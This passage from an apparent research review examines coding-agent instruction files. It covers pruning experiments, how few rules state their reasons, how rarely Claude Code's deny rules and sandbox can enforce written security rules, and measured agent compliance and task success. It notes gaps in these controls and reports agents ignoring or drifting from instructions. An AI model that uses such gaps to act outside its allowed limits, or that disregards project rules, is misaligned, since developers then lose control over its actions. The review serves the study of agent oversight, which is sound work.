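| What the maintainer could read | Average number of instructions | Excess over the original instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
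| Comments with earlier maintainers' reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

When the maintainers could read the reasons, almost all of the excess disappeared, and the responses met just as many requirements. This is good evidence that a maintainer without memory deletes more when it can read such notes. However, responses met 22.2% of the requirements with no instructions and 85.6% with the benchmark's original instructions, and both groups of maintainers closed only about a third of that gap.

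A short list of instructions isn't proof of good judgment. In a shorter run, maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks also ended up with very few instructions, but the share of requirements they met was 5.1 percentage points lower than for maintainers that read the right comments.

The format of the comments also mattered. Each followed a template with the failure behind the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Chakrabarti arrived at the template after trying five other formats, so a developer who only adds "because the tests are slow" to a rule shouldn't expect the same result.

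Chakrabarti acknowledges that the setting also differs from a real project. The requirements never changed, feedback came after every round, and two or three rules were enough. Real files have dozens of rules, some of which rarely apply. "Never run `make deploy`" might prevent one accident a year and look useless the rest of the time. For this reason, Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic pruning.

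A smaller test used 11 instruction files from real repositories, in the state they were in just before a wholesale rewrite. Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to that point and wrote a comment on every instruction. Sonnet 5 then pruned the file with or without the comments, and Haiku 4.5 attempted tasks taken from the project's later commits. Two other models judged how well the results followed the instructions that had survived the developers' rewrite:

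| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by the model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by the model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is less than seven percentage points. The gain over leaving the file alone is only about two points. The comments helped the model prune more without a loss, but its files were still more than three times as long as those the developers produced. The test covered only 11 files and one round of pruning, so it shows little more than that the idea might work in practice.

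### How many instructions give a reason?

Chakrabarti found that only 0.9% of instructions included a reason, whereas the census found one for about a quarter of directives. Both figures come from the same kinds of file, but the methods differ in three ways.

To find statements that gave a reason, Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that", while Zarzycki had a model read each statement in context. Chakrabarti's search would miss the reason in "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments" unless the list of phrases also included "to prevent".

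Chakrabarti and Zarzycki divide the text differently. Suppose a file contains "Never run `make deploy`. It sends the tables to every harbour at once." Chakrabarti splits the text into sentences, which separates the rule from its explanation. Zarzycki's method can keep the two together as a single statement.

**What they were looking for.** The census counts any rationale, including a general purpose such as keeping the tests fast. Chakrabarti is interested in why somebody added the rule in the first place. After checking 100 keyword matches by hand, Chakrabarti estimates that 1.5% of instructions state the failure they are meant to fix. (This is higher than the 0.9% for reasons of any kind, so the two figures presumably come from different keywords.)

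The 0.9% figure therefore underestimates how often developers explain their rules. But the census figure probably overestimates how often they record what a later maintainer would need to know before deleting a rule. For example, "to keep the tests fast" explains a rule's purpose, but not whether the tests would still be slow without it.

Neither count includes reasons that developers gave only in a commit message or a pull request. A maintainer who looked there might not find much, since the commit didn't make the reason clear for about two thirds of the rule changes that Cai and colleagues examined.

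## Are the written rules enforced, and do agents follow them?

Claude Code has a matching built-in control for only a small share of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files. For the rest, projects have to rely on the model to follow them or on their own checks. Agents follow many written instructions but skip some very simple ones, and it's unclear whether instruction files help agents complete more tasks.

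People often merge three questions about these files. Suppose an agent has to fix a wrong high-water time in the tide-table project:

- **Obedience:** does it use single quotes and add a test, as the file requires?
- **Success:** does it fix the time?
- **Harm:** does it leave `make deploy` alone?

An agent can correct the time but still use double quotes, or follow every style rule but still publish unfinished tables, so evidence about one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

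### What Claude Code's controls can inspect

Besides deny rules, Claude Code has *ask* rules, which require the user's approval before an action, and *allow* rules, which let an action go ahead without it. Each rule contains a pattern that the program compares with the agent's next action. The pattern can describe a shell command, the path of a file to read or edit, or a web domain to fetch from.

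The sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. It limits which files they can reach and which domains they can contact. Yan notes that a list of allowed domains blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a strict setting or an administrator locks the list. Another setting keeps named password files and environment variables away from sandboxed commands.

These controls can match a command, a path or a domain, but they can't check whether a commit contains a password or whether a release is under way. A hook can make some of these checks, but somebody has to write the code for it.

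A deny rule fully covers the instruction "do not run rails credentials" in Yan's files, because the forbidden action is a specific command. Yan's files also say "never commit secrets or tokens", which depends on what a commit contains. A deny rule on `git commit` would prevent the leak but also block every harmless commit, so the project needs an additional tool that scans the text for secrets.

### How many security rules have a matching control?

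Yan counted a control as a match only if it covered the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who has to approve it. A control didn't count if it also blocked many safe actions. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the 870 rules it had marked as security rules with a list of Claude Code's documented controls from August 2026. The two security practitioners made the same comparison for their sample of 180 segments, then settled their disagreements.

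| Who judged the match | Rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One practitioner, reading loosely | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Both practitioners, reading strictly | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

On the loose reading, a rule counted if a control could target its command, path or domain, even if the control left out the rest of the rule.

The model's figure is higher partly because it was prompted to count doubtful cases as matches. Only about 35% of its 144 matches met the strict standard. That leaves roughly 50 of the corrected total of about 1,160 security rules, or 4.3%, which matches the strict estimate apart from rounding.

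The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security rules (kappa 0.89), so the low figure doesn't come from erratic labelling. It depends mainly on how much of a rule a control has to cover. Yan describes four kinds of partial match that the strict standard rejects:

| What the control can't check | Example | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | A deny rule would block releases too, and an ask rule would interrupt every time |
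| Content | "never commit secrets" | The pattern covers the command, not the text of the commit |
| Meaning or system state | "the backend reads but never writes `portfolio.locked_amount`" | A file path doesn't show which value the code changes |
| The flow of data | "only LLM API calls leave the network" | A list of domains doesn't show what kind of data a request carries |

Some of these partial matches would still be useful. For example, an ask rule on `npm publish` prompts the developer each time, and they can refuse if no release is planned. The 4.4% covers only the rules that the controls can express in full, and partial controls could make a larger share safer.

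By the model's labels, matches were most common for destructive commands (31.5%) and rare for authorization (6.9%) and personal data (5.6%). This makes sense, since deleting something often involves a recognizable command. However, the labels are too generous, and the model often confused the families. A rule's wording gives little indication of whether it has a match. The model found one for 23% of rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not". In the older CLAUDE.md files from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection, it found matches for 25.1% of the security rules.

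The model also recorded a reason for each of the 726 rules without a match. It labelled 446 as checkable with extra code, such as a hook or a scanner, 181 as requiring judgment, and 99 as depending on information a control couldn't get. Nobody checked these labels, so they are only a rough guide to what better tools could achieve.

The share of security rules that projects enforce could be higher or lower than 4.4%. A team may use other means to enforce a rule that has no matching control, and a project may not have turned on a control that exists in Claude Code.

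Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because Claude Code accepts both enforceable and unenforceable rules without telling developers which are which. Yan suggests, among other things, that agent programs show next to each rule whether a control supports it.

### Do agents obey the instructions?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reports the most tightly controlled test. McMillan gave Claude Code an unambiguous instruction to start every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each function the agent wrote, producing 16,050 observations across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. In the sessions without an instruction file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so the agent added it in other sessions because of the instruction.

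With the instruction, Sonnet 4.6 usually complied in 60% to 68% of functions. McMillan changed four features of the files to see whether they made a difference:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
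| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with nested files too | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favored no effect by about ten or twenty to one. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

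The contradiction result is surprising, because the rule in AGENTS.md explicitly banned ordinary comments inside functions. The length result doesn't support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, at least for a single simple instruction. It also doesn't show that an agent can follow every rule in a 500-line file, because McMillan lengthened the files with other material and measured compliance with only one line.

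The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component and in 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, so it's too early to conclude that agents generally follow instructions less when editing code than when writing it from scratch.

Compliance also fell as sessions went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. An agent that starts with two-to-one odds of complying (67%) would have odds of 2 × 0.944<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.12 to one (53%), after ten more functions. The decline was uneven and absent from one of the three longer tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analyzing the data, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

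Compliance also differed between models, at 54.9% of functions for Opus 4.6 and 82.0% for Opus 4.7. However, Opus 4.7 ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let it think longer. The 82.0% also excludes the quarter of Opus 4.7's sessions in which it asked a question instead of writing code.

These rates don't measure how often an agent would break a prohibition. McMillan's instruction requires an extra step every time the agent writes a function, while a prohibition such as "Never run `make deploy`" only requires it to avoid one command, which it may have had no reason to run anyway.

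### Compliance in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked at real instructions and the commits that agents made while those instructions were in force. The files were for Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The study proceeded in three steps:

1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of instruction files. It kept 6,552 that were explicit, concrete and possible to check from the files in a commit. An instruction to run the linter fails this test, because the commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
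2. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one obedient and one not. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two pairs and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
3. They ran each script on the agents' commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had at least one such commit.

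Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the average. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every commit checked, and for 37.3% they complied in none. They followed the remaining 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly because half of the instructions were checked in three commits or fewer, and with a single commit the rate can only be 0% or 100%. But even among instructions checked in at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

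Faulty scripts may explain some of this split. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. A script with this fault may fail every commit, and one that checks for the wrong kind of violation may pass every commit, so in either case the agent would appear perfectly consistent.

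The scripts also checked whole files rather than only the lines the agent had changed. If an old file in the tide-table project contained double quotes, an agent that added one correct line could fail the check. An agent may also pass because it copied the single quotes in the surrounding code, regardless of AGENTS.md. The 59.8% therefore measures how often commits agree with the instructions, but not how often the instructions changed what the agent did.

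Voria and colleagues found higher compliance for Copilot (66.0%) than for Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%). Each agent worked on different projects with different rules, so this doesn't establish that Copilot follows rules better. Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often (63.6%) than those on testing (49.2%), the only difference between categories that remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. The instruction files come from a collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues made in 2025, so the agents behind these commits were probably weaker than those developers use now.

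Logs of agents at work are better evidence that the text changes behavior. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Agents also used these tools more when the researchers added the instruction file to a task than when they removed it, which suggests that the gap doesn't exist only because projects that mention a tool are more likely to need it.

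Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar effect in opshin, a compiler project whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. Khatri noticed this pattern after the fact, in a handful of tasks.

### Do agents complete more tasks?

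Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons to test whether the agent's code works. They used four agent-model combinations: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had added an instruction file. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

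Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on average in the popular projects and 2% in the others. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4%, and every combination except Claude Code improved. None of these changes was statistically significant. If developers' files made no difference, a change of at least 2.4% would occur by chance about one time in five.

The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). This is roughly what we would expect, because a generated file mostly contains what an agent can find in the code. For instance, nearly all of the files generated by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had an overview of the code, but agents with an instruction file didn't reach the relevant files any sooner than agents without one.

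Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and developer-written files by up to 19%. Agents with a file ran more tests, searched more and read more. Developers had asked for some of this extra work, and it may be worth the money, but it didn't clearly increase the number of tasks solved.

Later papers sometimes describe these results as more negative than they are. McMillan, for example, writes that the study found context files tend to reduce success. Success was lower on average with the generated files, but not with the developers' files, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

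### Faster, but not clearly cheaper

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents worked faster with an instruction file. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 124 small tasks from ten projects, each based on a real pull request of at most 100 changed lines:

| Median per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
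| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| All tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | +1.3% |

Output tokens are the text the model writes, including commands and code. They account for much of the running time because the model produces them one at a time. But they are only about 1% of all the tokens here, and the typical total hardly changed. The mean total fell by 9.9%, which suggests that the file helped most on a few very long runs, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* cites an earlier finding that AGENTS.md reduced generation costs by about 20%. If that refers to this study, the 20% is the drop in mean output tokens, not in total cost.

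Lulla and colleagues looked at 50 results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't test whether the code was correct, so the faster runs could include more mistakes.

Lulla and colleagues' results don't directly contradict Gloaguen and colleagues' finding on cost, because time, tokens and dollars are different measures. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose short tasks and used only files that covered the project's purpose, architecture and conventions.

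### A small experiment with two agents

Khatri tried to resolve the apparent disagreement by testing two agents on the same projects. In one condition the agent had no instruction file, in another it received the full AGENTS.md, and in the last it could look things up in a set of wiki pages. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition:

| What the agent received | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex with GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
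|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference between 53.3% and 55.6% is one successful run out of 45. But the experiment was too small to show that the files have no effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a 30-point improvement 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. Adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones, because an agent tends to either pass a task every time or fail it every time.

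Khatri also read some attempts that nearly succeeded. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Nothing in the project's AGENTS.md would have fixed this. Khatri concludes that agents fail for lack of skill rather than lack of knowledge about the project, which is plausible but based on only four attempts.

The choice of agent can't explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies, although Khatri suggests that they disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude. Of the four combinations of agent and model that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, two used Codex and only one used a Claude model.

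### Does the content of the rules matter?

Zhang and colleagues compared positive and negative rules and found that negative rules helped the agent, but also that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because an improvement from rules unrelated to the task can't come from following their advice. Perhaps any list of rules makes the model work more carefully. A project that gets better results after adding good rules therefore can't assume that those particular rules were responsible.

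Passing tests is also a poor measure of what many instruction files are for. Following the rule on single quotes won't help the tide-table agent pass more tests, and neither will following rules on commit messages, pull-request descriptions or most code style. A file can therefore do what its developers want without raising the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend using the files for unusual practices that an agent couldn't learn from the existing code or documentation.

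### Do harmful actions become rarer?

This question has the least evidence. McMillan tested a harmless comment, and Gloaguen, Khatri and Lulla measured success, speed or cost. As a precaution, Khatri also blocked the agents from committing or pushing code and cut off their access to GitHub, so the experiment couldn't show whether a written rule would have stopped them.

Voria and colleagues could evaluate only 18 security instructions, and average compliance with them was 58.6%. Their method also relies on commits, which may show no sign that an agent read a password file, deleted a local database or ran `make deploy`. They point to a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that tests whether four agents follow projects' policies on AI contributions, including bans. Breaking a ban matters to maintainers, but it's a different kind of harm from losing data.

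Qu and colleagues' experiment comes closer, but it tested a scope statement in the request, not a line in AGENTS.md. The difference between the two could be large if compliance declines during a session, as McMillan's data suggest.

A direct test would give an agent the same risky tasks with and without a written prohibition, then count the violations. Serious mistakes are rare, so this would take many sessions. Suppose an agent wrongly deploys the tide tables in 2% of sessions, and a line in AGENTS.md cuts this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 sessions with the line and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could use situations where violations are more likely, as Qu and colleagues did, but the results would then apply less well to ordinary work.

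A deny rule is much easier to test. The developer can ask the agent to run `make deploy` in a safe copy of the project and see whether Claude Code blocks the command.
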